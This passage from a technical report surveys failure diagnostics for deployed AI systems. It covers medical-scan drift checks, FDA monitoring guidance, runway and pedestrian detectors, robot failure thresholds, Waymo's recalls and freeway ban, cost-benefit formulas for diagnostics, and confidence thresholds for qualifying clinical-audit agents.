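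All versions did worse on the 1% of patients with the highest scores, but below that level, the versions from other hospitals performed about equally well whether the score was low or high. A warning would therefore have been informative for a few extreme cases but would have missed most of the patients with poor predictions.

The largest errors in the study had a different cause. At Amsterdam University Medical Center, 2.2% of cardiac surgery patients returned or died within seven days. The version from Maasstad hospital predicted 6.0% on average, which is unsurprising because Maasstad does no cardiac surgery. But the version from OLVG, another Amsterdam hospital, predicted 8.5%, although about half of OLVG's own patients had had cardiac surgery. Dam and colleagues suggest that the hospitals' surgical techniques and discharge rules differ. If so, patients with the same measurements can have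 different risks at the two hospitals, and no check on the measurements alone could detect that. The OLVG version still ranked these patients nearly as well as the local one (AUROC 0.76 against 0.77), so recalibration with local outcomes could fix much of the problem.

Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, predicted deaths from the first 48 hours of intensive-care records. They tested two diagnostics on artificial outliers instead, which they made by altering copies of the records. One diagnostic was an ensemble, and the other used the same kind of distance-preserving network as TRUECAM. The threshold flagged 30% of patients whose records were unaltered, which is a high rate of false alarms.

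| Alteration | Missed by ensemble | Missed by distance-preserving network |
|---|---|---|
| Entries replaced with random numbers | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Entries replaced with other patients' entries | 33.7% | 22.3% |

The swapped entries are harder to detect because each is realistic by itself and only the combination is odd. The distance-preserving network did better on both tests, but Lindenmeyer and colleagues note that part of its advantage may be lost in records because they used a transformer, whose attention layers don't preserve distances. They also say nobody knows how closely the altered records resemble real unusual patients, since some may combine conditions that never occur together. The techniques carry over from images to records, but this study doesn't show they catch real failures there.

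### What US regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical AI devices before companies can sell them. Its main document on monitoring them once they are on sale, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is a draft with non-binding recommendations, marked "not for implementation". The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that the draft advises manufacturers to have a monitoring plan and to look for changes in performance, inputs and context of use. A manufacturer could monitor the inputs by testing whether recent scans differ from a reference sample.

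The FDA usually does not require such a plan for a device cleared for its similarity to one already on sale. It may require one for a new type of device, or as a condition of approval for the highest-risk devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, as HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* notes. But if a radiologist notices a bad liver outline and corrects it, the error may never appear in those reports.

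For updates, a manufacturer can get FDA approval in advance for specified changes to a device, through a predetermined change control plan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the plan includes performance requirements, and a change that follows it needs no further application if the device remains safe and effective. The FDA finalized its guidance on what to put in these plans in August 2025, but the guidance is non-binding. In June 2026, the FDA (2026) placed one type of radiology measurement software with such a plan in its middle risk class, subject to special controls. Since an update can make a diagnostic's old threshold unsuitable, a sensible plan would also cover how the manufacturer will choose and test a new one.

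The FDA is still collecting evidence on which monitoring methods work. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) says that static benchmarks and tests on past data "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". In it, the FDA asks which methods companies and hospitals already use at scale, how they detect changes in inputs and outputs, and what triggers a closer assessment. The request states that it sets no regulatory expectations. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) opened a similar consultation on devices that use generative AI, which also covers monitoring after release. The January 2025 draft may soon become final, as Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalizing it is one of the FDA's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026.

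## Results in aircraft, road vehicles and robots

A landing aircraft or a moving car needs a response to a flagged input within seconds, whereas a hospital can set a flagged scan aside until a radiologist is free. A diagnostic that rejects too many good inputs can also make the whole aircraft or car system useless.

### Three checks on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft's camera. Another part of the system can then work out the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the image. The detector is a small version of YOLO, a family of fast networks that find objects in images. The researchers kept the 7,868 of 12,212 synthetic training images that met the stated conditions. They trained the detector on images of 22 runways and used images of five others for tuning.

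Three checks run in series, the first two before the detector and the third after it:

- **Flight position.** Navigation sensors supply the aircraft's position and tilt, and a program compares them with written limits. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and descending at an angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. The stated conditions also require clear daylight, but the dataset has no record of weather or lighting, so this check ignores both.
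- **Image properties.** A program measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. It flags the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images, for instance in the outermost 1%.
- **Internal values.** For each runway the detector finds, a program reads the values in the network's last layer before the output. It compares them with minimum and maximum values recorded from correct detections in training, much like the bounding-box score for image classifiers.

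The researchers judged the checks by three measures, each a share of all images:

safety gain = images the detector gets wrong and the check rejects / all images

residual hazard = images the detector gets wrong and the check accepts / all images

availability cost = images the detector gets right and the check rejects / all images

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the detector's error rate. An image counted as correct only if it had no extra or missing boxes and the overlap between each predicted box and the true one was at least 70% of their combined area.

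The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. The last column of the table is calculated from the others and gives the detector's error rate on the remaining images.

| Checks | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Flight position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
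| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Position and internal values | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three checks caught about half of the errors. But they also rejected 39% of the images the detector got right, and the error rate fell only from 20.2% among all images to 17.7% among accepted ones. The first two checks did little better than rejecting images at random. About 22% of the images each of them flagged were errors, compared with 20% of all images and 38% of those flagged by the check on internal values.

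Dario and colleagues conclude that the checks complement each other because the safety gain from using them together is nearly the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, since three checks that rejected images randomly and independently would show the same pattern. Some of the position check's "wrong" rejections shouldn't count against it, because the images were taken outside the written limits, where nobody claims the detector should work.

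The image-property check flags an image when any of four properties falls in the lowest or highest 1% of the training values, so it should flag at most about 8% of images like those in training. It flagged 19% of the test images, perhaps because the training data covered only 22 runways, too few to show how much runways and their surroundings vary.

### What happens when the images get worse

The researchers then altered all 2,212 images in 15 ways by adding brightness, two kinds of blur, fog or random noise, each at three strengths. The position data stayed the same, so the first check could not detect the changes. The table shows the other two checks' results on four of the 15 versions, again as shares of all images.

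| Alteration | Detector's errors | Image properties: gain / cost | Internal values: gain / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, strong | 29.3% | 28.1% / 66.6% | 8.0% / 9.0% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 42.1% / 57.9% | 9.4% / 11.6% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% / 13.4% | 6.2% / 10.8% |
| Random noise, strong | 81.6% | 81.6% / 18.4% | 4.7% / 8.5% |

The image-property check rejected every image under defocus blur and random noise, so it caught every error. In strong fog, the detector still got 71% of the images right, but the check rejected 94% of the ones it got right. Frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, but the check rejected no more images than it had on the clean set, presumably because this blur barely changes the four properties.

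The check on internal values, the best of the three on clean images, caught only 6% of the errors under strong noise. It depends on the same network that the noise disrupts. This supports running a check on the raw image first, even though that check added almost nothing on clean images.

Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable in rare conditions like these, but they conclude that during normal operation the checks make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

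### Checking that the model has found the runway

Valentin and colleagues look inside the model for the features it needs. Their landing model locates the runway's four corners, which a program can use to calculate the camera's position. An error of more than two pixels can put that estimate off by hundreds of metres. The model's median error on test images was 1.9 pixels.

The model divides each image into 256 patches and represents each patch *z* as a list of 384 numbers. The researchers approximate this list as a sum of a few directions chosen from a learned collection of 512:

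z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂, with at most eight of the x values different from zero

Some directions respond to runway edges or threshold markings, others to a simulator's colours or textures. The researchers sorted them by how evenly each was active across the four sources of their images, a flight simulator and three kinds of satellite imagery. A direction's score is the standard deviation of its activation rate across the sources, divided by the mean. A direction active in 10%, 11%, 9% and 10% of patches scores 0.07, while one active in 30%, 1%, 1% and 0% scores 1.6. The researchers classed the half with the lower scores as content and the other half as style.

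The diagnostic then estimates the chance that the model has found what it needs:

chance = σ(b + Σ βⱼaⱼ), with b ≤ 0 and every βⱼ ≥ 0

Here aⱼ is 1 if direction j is active in a summary of the image and 0 otherwise, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Because b can't be positive and no β can be negative, the diagnostic rates the image as untrustworthy by default, and active directions can only raise that rating. A version that used only 34 of the 512 directions reached an AUROC of 0.96, and 78% of those were content directions.

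The bad cases in that test were image sections with all four runway corners out of view. The result therefore shows only that the diagnostic can tell whether a runway is there, which a separate runway detector might do as well. It doesn't show that the diagnostic catches errors on images that do contain a runway. The sorting into content and style can also mistake style for content. If all four sources show clear skies, a direction that responds to clear skies will count as content.

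#### How this fits European guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning in aircraft. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024) extends it to "Level 2" systems, which can take decisions automatically under human oversight. Valentin and colleagues identify three targets for monitoring during operation in this guidance:

- The model's input, under the objective labeled EXP-05. The runway detector's position and image-property checks belong here.
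- The model's output, under EXP-06 and EXP-07. Examples are uncertainty estimates and checks that the predicted corners form a possible runway.
- The model's "situation representation", meaning its internal picture of the scene, under HF-01, HF-03 and HF-05.

They argue that engineers have established methods for the first two but not the third, and offer their diagnostic for the third. An inspector can look at the image patches that activate each direction, which is useful for certification. But a model that relies on the right features isn't necessarily accurate. A version trained from scratch relied on content about as much as the main model (80% against 82%), yet its median error was 3.2 pixels.

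The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still being developed. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to complete the work.

### Pedestrians that a detector misses

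A camera system that overlooks a pedestrian produces no box and no confidence score, so there is no output for a diagnostic to doubt. Zimmermann and colleagues trained their failure predictor for this case. It compares the internal features of a YOLO detector with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model that learned from unlabeled pictures. A small network turns each set of features into a list of 64 numbers, *a* and *b*, and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

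score = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Training raises the score for images in which the detector found everyone and lowers it for images in which it missed someone. The system accepts an image only if its score is above 0.843. Two random lists of 64 numbers almost never score that high, so if either model produces meaningless output, the system will probably give a warning.

On ordinary photographs, the score separated images in which the detector missed a person from the rest with an AUROC of 0.93, while three monitors based on unfamiliarity reached only 0.53 to 0.54. Training on labels accounts for only part of this lead. Another monitor was trained on the same labels but used only DINO's features. The detector found 69% of the people in the images that monitor accepted, compared with 84.5% in those accepted by the full method.

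Bad weather matters more for driving than the drawings and tattoos in the same study. Without a monitor, the detector found 66.1% of the people in photographs with rain, snow or fog. In the images that the full method accepted, it found 71.4%. This reduced the share of people missed by 16%, compared with a 57% reduction on ordinary photographs.

None of these images were collected as road footage. An image counts as unsafe if the detector misses even one person, so the method probably rejects crowded scenes more often, but a car still has to handle crowded crossings. The method also runs DINO alongside the detector, which adds a delay that the researchers did not measure. They suggest checking only every few frames.

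### Robot arms and a threshold that changes with time

A robot that learns from human demonstrations can fail in many ways. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows a robot program meant to put a square nut on a peg. The program sometimes dropped the nut early or late, left it tilted, or never picked it up. Collecting examples of every failure is impractical, so the paper's method, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful runs.

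At each step, FAIL-Detect computes a score for how unusual the situation looks. The version that worked best uses a network trained to turn camera and position data from successful runs into noise with a known bell-shaped distribution. The score is the squared distance of the network's output from the centre of that distribution, which tends to be larger when the data are unfamiliar.

Scores also vary during a normal run. They might be low while an arm approaches a towel and high while it folds it, so a single threshold would be too loose for one phase or too strict for the other. FAIL-Detect sets a separate threshold for each moment:

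1. Record the scores from a set of successful runs and divide the runs into two groups.
2. In the first group, calculate the average score μ(t) at each time t, and a width s(t) that can reflect how much the scores vary at that time.
3. For each run in the second group, find the largest value of (score − μ(t)) / s(t) over the whole run.
4. Choose h so that 95% of these largest values are at or below it. The threshold at time t is μ(t) + h × s(t).

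Suppose h is 1.5. If the average score during the approach is 20 with a width of 4, the threshold is 26. If the average during the fold is 60 with a width of 15, the threshold is 82.5. A score of 50 would then trigger a warning during the approach but be normal during the fold.

Step 3 uses the largest value from each run, so the 5% false-alarm rate applies to a whole run and doesn't build up with every step. Like other forms of conformal prediction, the method loses this guarantee when conditions change. It also needs at least 19 runs in the second group for a 95% guarantee, but some tests on real robots had only 12 to 18.

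Xu and colleagues tested detection scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, in which a pair of robot arms folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures use whichever score did best in each test, so a team that has to choose one in advance would probably get somewhat lower accuracy. The alarms often came when the robot made a visible mistake, such as letting a nut slip from its gripper.

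In simulation, the thresholds still worked after the researchers moved the camera by 10 cm mid-task. On the real robots, most versions flagged nearly every run when the towel was crumpled or a new colour, sometimes including almost all the successful runs. Setting thresholds on successful runs under the new conditions helped, but someone has to collect those runs first. The researchers say many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky, so the warnings weren't entirely unreasonable.

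Later work applies thresholds of this kind to robots that follow written instructions. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether training on deliberately altered examples makes failure detection more reliable when conditions change. *FailureSpot* (2026) also tries to identify when a failure begins, using recordings in which people marked the moment the robot first clearly went wrong.

### An inspection robot that names the problem

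A warning is more useful if it shows what to do next. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) built a diagnostic for a four-legged robot that reads gauges in offices and industrial sites. They trained one model to predict the next video frame in successful inspections and another to predict it in known kinds of failure, such as a partly hidden gauge. Each model has a fixed threshold for its prediction error.

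If only the success model predicts the video well, the inspection counts as a success. If only the failure model does, the inspection counts as a known failure, and the robot notes the gauge for a later visit. If neither does, the video contains an anomaly, such as glare or blur, and the robot can zoom in and try again.

The test used 135 videos of about ten seconds each. With thresholds that accepted 90% of the earlier videos of each kind, the best practical score classified about 91% correctly in each of the three groups. When the thresholds accepted 95%, accuracy fell to 76% for successes and 77% for anomalies. The researchers compared these settings on the test videos, so the 91% may be somewhat too high.

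At the 95% setting, the diagnostic reached its decision an average of 1.8 to 3.5 seconds before a human observer could. In a live trial, however, each classification took about three minutes, mostly because the models ran on a remote computer. That delay is acceptable for reading a gauge but too long for avoiding a pedestrian.

### Acting on a warning while moving

Detection is easier in some ways on these machines than in a hospital or a chatbot. Navigation sensors keep working when fog blocks the camera's view, and engineers can inspect and certify a rule about altitude or distance much more easily than a learned score. The inputs also arrive in sequence, so a monitor can check several before the machine reacts. Suppose a car's monitor wrongly flags 10% of frames at random, and the camera takes ten frames a second. Over three seconds, the chance of at least one false alarm is 96%. If the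 car reacts only to three flagged frames in a row, the chance falls to about 2.5%, but the car reacts a fifth of a second later, after travelling about 3 metres further at 50 km/h. Fog or a dirty lens affects every frame, so this rule doesn't remove the false alarms they cause.

Deciding how to respond to a warning is harder than producing one. A person can't review an image in a fifth of a second, and stopping a car in a fast lane may itself cause an accident. Hodge and colleagues therefore argue that engineers need to plan for detection when they design the whole system, including how it will hand over control or fall back to a safer mode. Their review describes systems that switch to a simpler safety controller, and one called FORTRESS that plans escape routes for mobile robots as they move. They also warn against treating high accuracy as proof of safety, since a 1% failure rate can still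 lead to serious hazards.

A pilot can usually respond to a warning by abandoning the landing and circling for another attempt. If fog caused the warning, the second approach will probably trigger it again, so the aircraft also needs a way to land without the camera.

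## Whether diagnostics pay off in narrow, stepwise deployment

An organisation can start using an AI system on a small part of its work, with people checking the output, and give it more independence as evidence accumulates. A hospital might begin with the liver scans of one department, and a taxi company with the streets of one town. Many of these deployments will stay small, so a diagnostic has to pay for its own development and maintenance at that scale.

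### What a diagnostic does at each step

A typical rollout has four steps:

1. **Silent running.** The system processes real inputs, but nobody acts on its output. The diagnostic doesn't protect anyone yet. Engineers use this time to count failures, choose a threshold and measure false alarms. Google's mammography team found out during silent running in London that its old threshold no longer worked.
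2. **Full review.** Staff use the output but check all of it. The diagnostic can show them where to look hardest, and their corrections provide labeled failures. It doesn't reduce the number of reviews.
3. **Confident cases only.** The system acts alone on inputs that the diagnostic accepts and refers the rest. Missed failures now reach patients or customers, so someone should also review a random sample of the accepted outputs.
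4. **Wider scope.** The organisation adds another hospital, road type or kind of document. The old threshold comes from the old inputs, so the new part should start again with silent running. Meanwhile, a check against the operational design domain can keep the system out of areas that nobody has approved, and drift tests can show whether familiar areas have changed.

How long a system needs to run silently depends on how often it fails. Collecting 30 failures takes about 1,000 inputs if the system fails on 3% of them, but about 30,000 if it fails on 0.1%.

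### What a diagnostic is worth

Suppose the system would otherwise run without any checks. The value of adding a diagnostic is then:

value = N[f·s·(L − R) − (1 − f)(1 − c)R] − F

N is the number of inputs and f is the share on which the system fails. The diagnostic has sensitivity s and specificity c. L is the loss from an uncaught failure, R is the cost of reviewing one flagged input, and F is the fixed cost of building the diagnostic and choosing its threshold. Each failure the diagnostic catches saves L but costs R to review, and each false alarm costs R without saving anything.

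This example uses the 3% failure rate and 88% specificity from the liver-scan study, with a somewhat lower sensitivity of 90%. It assumes that an uncaught failure costs $500, a review $10 and the diagnostic $50,000. Per input, catching failures saves 0.027 × $490 = $13.23 and false alarms cost 0.97 × 0.12 × $10 = $1.16. The net gain is $12.07 per input, so the diagnostic breaks even after about 4,100 inputs.

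If an uncaught failure costs only $50, catching failures saves $1.08 per input, which is less than the false alarms cost, so the diagnostic loses about 8 cents per input and never breaks even. A threshold that flags fewer inputs might produce a small gain. With 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity, for example, the diagnostic would gain about 36 cents per input, but would need about 141,000 inputs to recover the $50,000.

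With the $500 loss, the break-even point depends more on how often the system fails than on the diagnostic's sensitivity. Lowering sensitivity from 90% to 75% raises it from 4,100 inputs to about 5,100, while lowering the failure rate from 3% to 1% raises it from 4,100 to about 15,500. The formula also assumes that reviewers correct every flagged failure. If they correct only half, the break-even point rises to about 9,400 inputs.

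Staff could also keep reviewing every input, which is another alternative to using diagnostics. In the $500 example, full review costs $10 per input and prevents $15 in losses, for a gain of $5 per input with no fixed cost. The table shows the total gain compared with no checks.

| Inputs | Full review | Diagnostic |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $10,000 | −$25,900 |
| 5,000 | $25,000 | $10,300 |
| 10,000 | $50,000 | $70,700 |

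The diagnostic becomes a better choice than full review only after about 7,100 inputs. A team with fewer inputs is better off continuing to review all of them, unless it can find a cheaper diagnostic.

Full review is also better than the diagnostic if failures are very costly. Per 1,000 inputs, the diagnostic avoids about 857 reviews but misses three failures, or one failure for every 286 reviews avoided. At $10 per review, it is better than full review only if a failure costs less than about $2,860. Even ignoring the fixed cost, this diagnostic is therefore the best of the three options only when a failure costs between about $53 and $2,860.

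### Does the benefit depend on broad adoption?

The formula does not depend on how many other organisations use the system. If a diagnostic flags a bad liver outline and a radiologist corrects it, the patient benefits even if no other hospital uses the software.

Diagnosis can also be easier when a system's scope is narrow. Detectors of unfamiliar text did best when acceptable use was narrowly defined. In *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues (2026) argue that AI can approach physicians' performance only on tasks with standardized inputs, stable operating conditions and measurable endpoints. A diagnostic's threshold is also more likely to stay valid under those conditions.

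But at a small site with 1,000 inputs a year, the $50,000 diagnostic would take more than four years to break even, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. The site would also have only about 30 failures a year for setting and testing a threshold, and it would find them all only if someone reviewed every output.

Model updates add to the cost. If choosing and testing a new threshold costs $15,000 and the model changes twice a year, the site would need about 2,500 inputs a year to cover the $30,000. With 1,000 inputs, it would lose money every year, even if the original diagnostic had been free.

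The narrow start can also give false reassurance. If a system handles 10,000 inputs without a failure, its true failure rate on such inputs is probably below 0.03%, but that estimate doesn't apply to inputs that occur only in the wider scope.

Some benefits grow with adoption. If a vendor spreads $40,000 of development costs over ten hospitals and each spends $10,000 on its own threshold, the cost per hospital falls from $50,000 to $14,000, and the break-even point falls to about 1,200 inputs. Hospitals can also pool their failures to estimate the diagnostic's sensitivity more precisely. A diagnostic that catches all 13 failures at one hospital might still have a true sensitivity of 75%, but if it caught all 130 failures at ten similar hospitals, its sensitivity would almost certainly be above 97%. Pooling works only if the hospitals use the same model and threshold on similar scans.

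A diagnostic can be worthwhile for society but not for the organisation that pays for it. A hospital, for example, pays for the software and the reviews, while the patient or an insurer may bear most of the loss from a mistake. *Meeting the Moment*, a paper on AI in medical diagnosis, notes that many health systems have very thin margins and that US payment arrangements for such tools were still at an early stage.

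The paper also describes how an earlier generation of tools disappeared after limited success, partly because they took so much effort to use and maintain. Programs such as MYCIN, from the 1970s and 1980s, used hand-written rules to suggest diagnoses. Clinicians had to enter patient data a second time, and updating the rules often required cumbersome manual work. Some programs also failed to generalise to new settings.

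### Waymo's expansion and its recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has expanded by area and by type of road. In 2018 it restricted its driverless tests in California to parts of five towns, and its executives wrote that they would expand the area "as we gain confidence and experience" (Automotive Fleet). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a process that includes trials on closed courses and then phased testing on public roads.

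In November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger operational design domain for Waymo, whose map shows the approved area in the north of the state. The company was then providing more than 1 million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to CBS News. It also opened freeway rides to the public that month, according to Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), Waymo then asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to accept an updated safety plan for a larger territory and a new vehicle. The commission approved it in August, more than six months later (CPUC, 2026).

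Waymo's service is large enough to spread the fixed cost of a diagnostic easily. The number of vehicles in its recalls, a rough guide to fleet size, rose from 1,212 in the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) to 4,488 in November 2026. Its recent problems involve particular road situations, some of which the recall documents describe in detail. Manufacturers write these reports for NHTSA, so the stated causes are Waymo's own account.

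| Recall | What the cars did | Did they respond to the hazard at first? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Moved off while a school bus still had its red lights flashing or stop arm out | Yes, they had stopped or were stopping | Software update |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for a flooded lane | Yes, the car in the reported event detected the water | Restrictions on where and when cars drive, with a final fix to follow |
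| July 2026 | Drove into freeway construction zones | Not always | Software update |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Unclear | No freeway driving, with a final fix to follow |
| November 2026 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | Yes, the car first followed the officer's directions | Software update |

A detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have been enough in at least three of these cases. The flood is the clearest example. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit that detected water it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but still drove on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped for school buses but set off too early. The police-signal recall followed a collision in which the car had begun to follow an officer's directions before something temporarily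 blocked its view of the officer or otherwise obstructed the officer.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix on two days in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The report attributes this to failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A better detector could help with the recognition failure, but correcting the priorities would need a different fix.

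Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began to resume freeway service on 25 June. The update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, correct the priorities, and slow the car when it detected a possible zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. Yet *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the new recall documents, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. These counts don't show whether the update reduced the incident rate, because calculating a rate also requires the number of freeway trips or closures the cars encountered.

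On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department as citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". The department also considered an incident in which a car appeared to try to get around a police traffic break. The restriction will remain until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the California halt as the company's second on the state's freeways that year.

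The case supports both sides of the argument. Years of driving on city streets could not show how the cars would handle a closed freeway lane at speed, and phased testing did not prevent the failures. But because freeway driving was a separate part of the operational design domain, Waymo could withdraw it and keep the rest of its service. Waymo drove on freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), though Paoletto and Potter count 15 areas. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

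The flood and closed-lane recalls also show that an operator can narrow the conditions under which a system runs when a failure could do serious harm and a person can't review each decision in time. Waymo did this with its cars, in the flood case through weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps.

Monitoring the whole fleet might also have helped. Five cars made the same mistake in Phoenix on 19 April, and seven did in the Bay Area on 18 May. If the first car's entry had triggered a warning to the others, some might have avoided the zone. The recall report doesn't give the time between entries, so a warning might have come too late. A company can build such a monitor by itself, but outside information can reach every operator. Under California's new rules, local emergency officials can declare temporary no-entry zones for driverless cars, Sierra Daily News reports.

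Fixes also need monitoring after release. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's school-bus update had worked. Most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal.

### Letting medical systems decide only the confident cases

Breast screening has some of the best evidence for letting AI decide only the cases it is confident about. In the Dutch study of past mammograms, two radiologists normally read each examination, so letting the AI decide 38% of them would save 760 readings per 1,000 women. It would also find 0.1 fewer cancers per 1,000 women. Taken at face value, that is one missed cancer for every 7,600 readings saved, compared with one failure for every 286 reviews in the $500 example. The difference was only about four cancers in the whole study, so the true ratio could be much better or worse.

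In the prospective Spanish trial, recalls rose by 15%, and a hospital would have to subtract their cost from what it saved on reading. The radiologists also used the AI on the examinations they still read, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of letting the AI decide cases alone.

The same approach could apply to normal chest X-rays. Suppose a program signs off 100 of every 1,000 X-rays as clearly normal and a radiologist reads the rest. At $10 a reading, the hospital saves $1,000. A single missed abnormality that costs more than $1,000 would cancel the savings. The program therefore has to be right almost every time it signs off an X-ray, which may mean leaving many normal ones to the radiologist.

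In practice, hospitals use AI more cautiously than these studies do. Obuchowicz and colleagues say that hospitals routinely use AI for narrow tasks in radiology, but that a physician makes the final decision in all the deployments they reviewed. Most of this use therefore corresponds to full review. Other areas of medicine have exceptions, such as IDx-DR, a program that diagnoses diabetic eye disease autonomously. *Meeting the Moment* notes that IDx-DR received a US billing code in 2020.

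One common use is triage, in which a program moves scans with signs of a brain haemorrhage or a blocked lung artery to the top of the radiologist's list. Obuchowicz and colleagues cite reductions of up to 40% in the time it takes staff to learn of an urgent finding. Because a radiologist still reads every scan, a case the program misses is usually read in its normal turn, so each failure does less harm than if the program decided alone. A hospital can also benefit even if no others adopt the software.

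Better diagnostics alone may not take hospitals beyond this point. Obuchowicz and colleagues list unresolved legal liability among the obstacles to greater autonomy. Even if a hospital could save money by letting a program sign off on high-confidence cases, it might decline because it doesn't know who would be liable for a missed cancer.

### Qualifying an AI agent for office work

Companies face a similar choice when an AI agent handles professional work. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a method for deciding how much of that work a person must review. They tested it on 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the patient's records, applies a clinical standard and returns one of four verdicts, along with its confidence in that verdict.

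The diagnostic is a threshold on that stated confidence. The system accepts answers above it and sends the rest to a clinician. If a share k of answers is accepted, the reliability of the whole arrangement is:

reliability = k × accuracy on accepted answers + (1 − k) × reviewers' accuracy

The researchers chose each agent's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability was at least 76%. They assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the flagged cases right, and did not have clinicians review them. The table shows five of the 16 agents. The accuracy figures come from the half used to choose thresholds, and the other figures come from the test half.

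| Agent's model | Accuracy alone | Cases reviewed | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Qualified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

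Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more reviews. Sonnet 5's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better (AUROC 0.68 versus 0.60). Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, so no threshold short of reviewing everything was suitable.

These percentages depend partly on which thresholds were available. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the highest AUROC, 0.71, but 61.9% of its cases needed review because its nearest usable threshold gave much more reliability than the target required. MiniMax M3 had the same accuracy on its own and a lower AUROC, but only 33.9% of its cases needed review.

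A small margin above the target can be hard to confirm. GLM-5.2's estimated reliability was only 0.2 percentage points above the target. Even if that estimate were exactly right, confirming it at the same level of confidence would take on the order of 100,000 test cases. Chatrath and colleagues calculate that GLM-5.2 could instead have qualified if about 32% of cases were reviewed, up from 11%.

A small deployment should therefore aim above its target. When Chatrath and colleagues added a margin of 5 percentage points to choose thresholds, 95% of the resulting arrangements qualified across all the targets they tried, compared with 46% without the margin. Adding the margin requires more review than the estimate alone would.

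A target of 76% is also low for clinical work. At a target of 85%, the diagnostic saved very little work, because every agent needed a person to review more than 90% of its cases. The assumed accuracy of the reviewers made targets above 90% impossible.

Even at 76%, the savings are worthwhile only if preventing an error is worth less than the work of 16 reviews. Compared with full review, Sonnet 5's threshold would save about 704 reviews per 1,000 cases and add about 44 errors, or one for every 16 reviews saved. This tradeoff might suit a first pass through old records for statistics, but not an audit that determines a patient's treatment.

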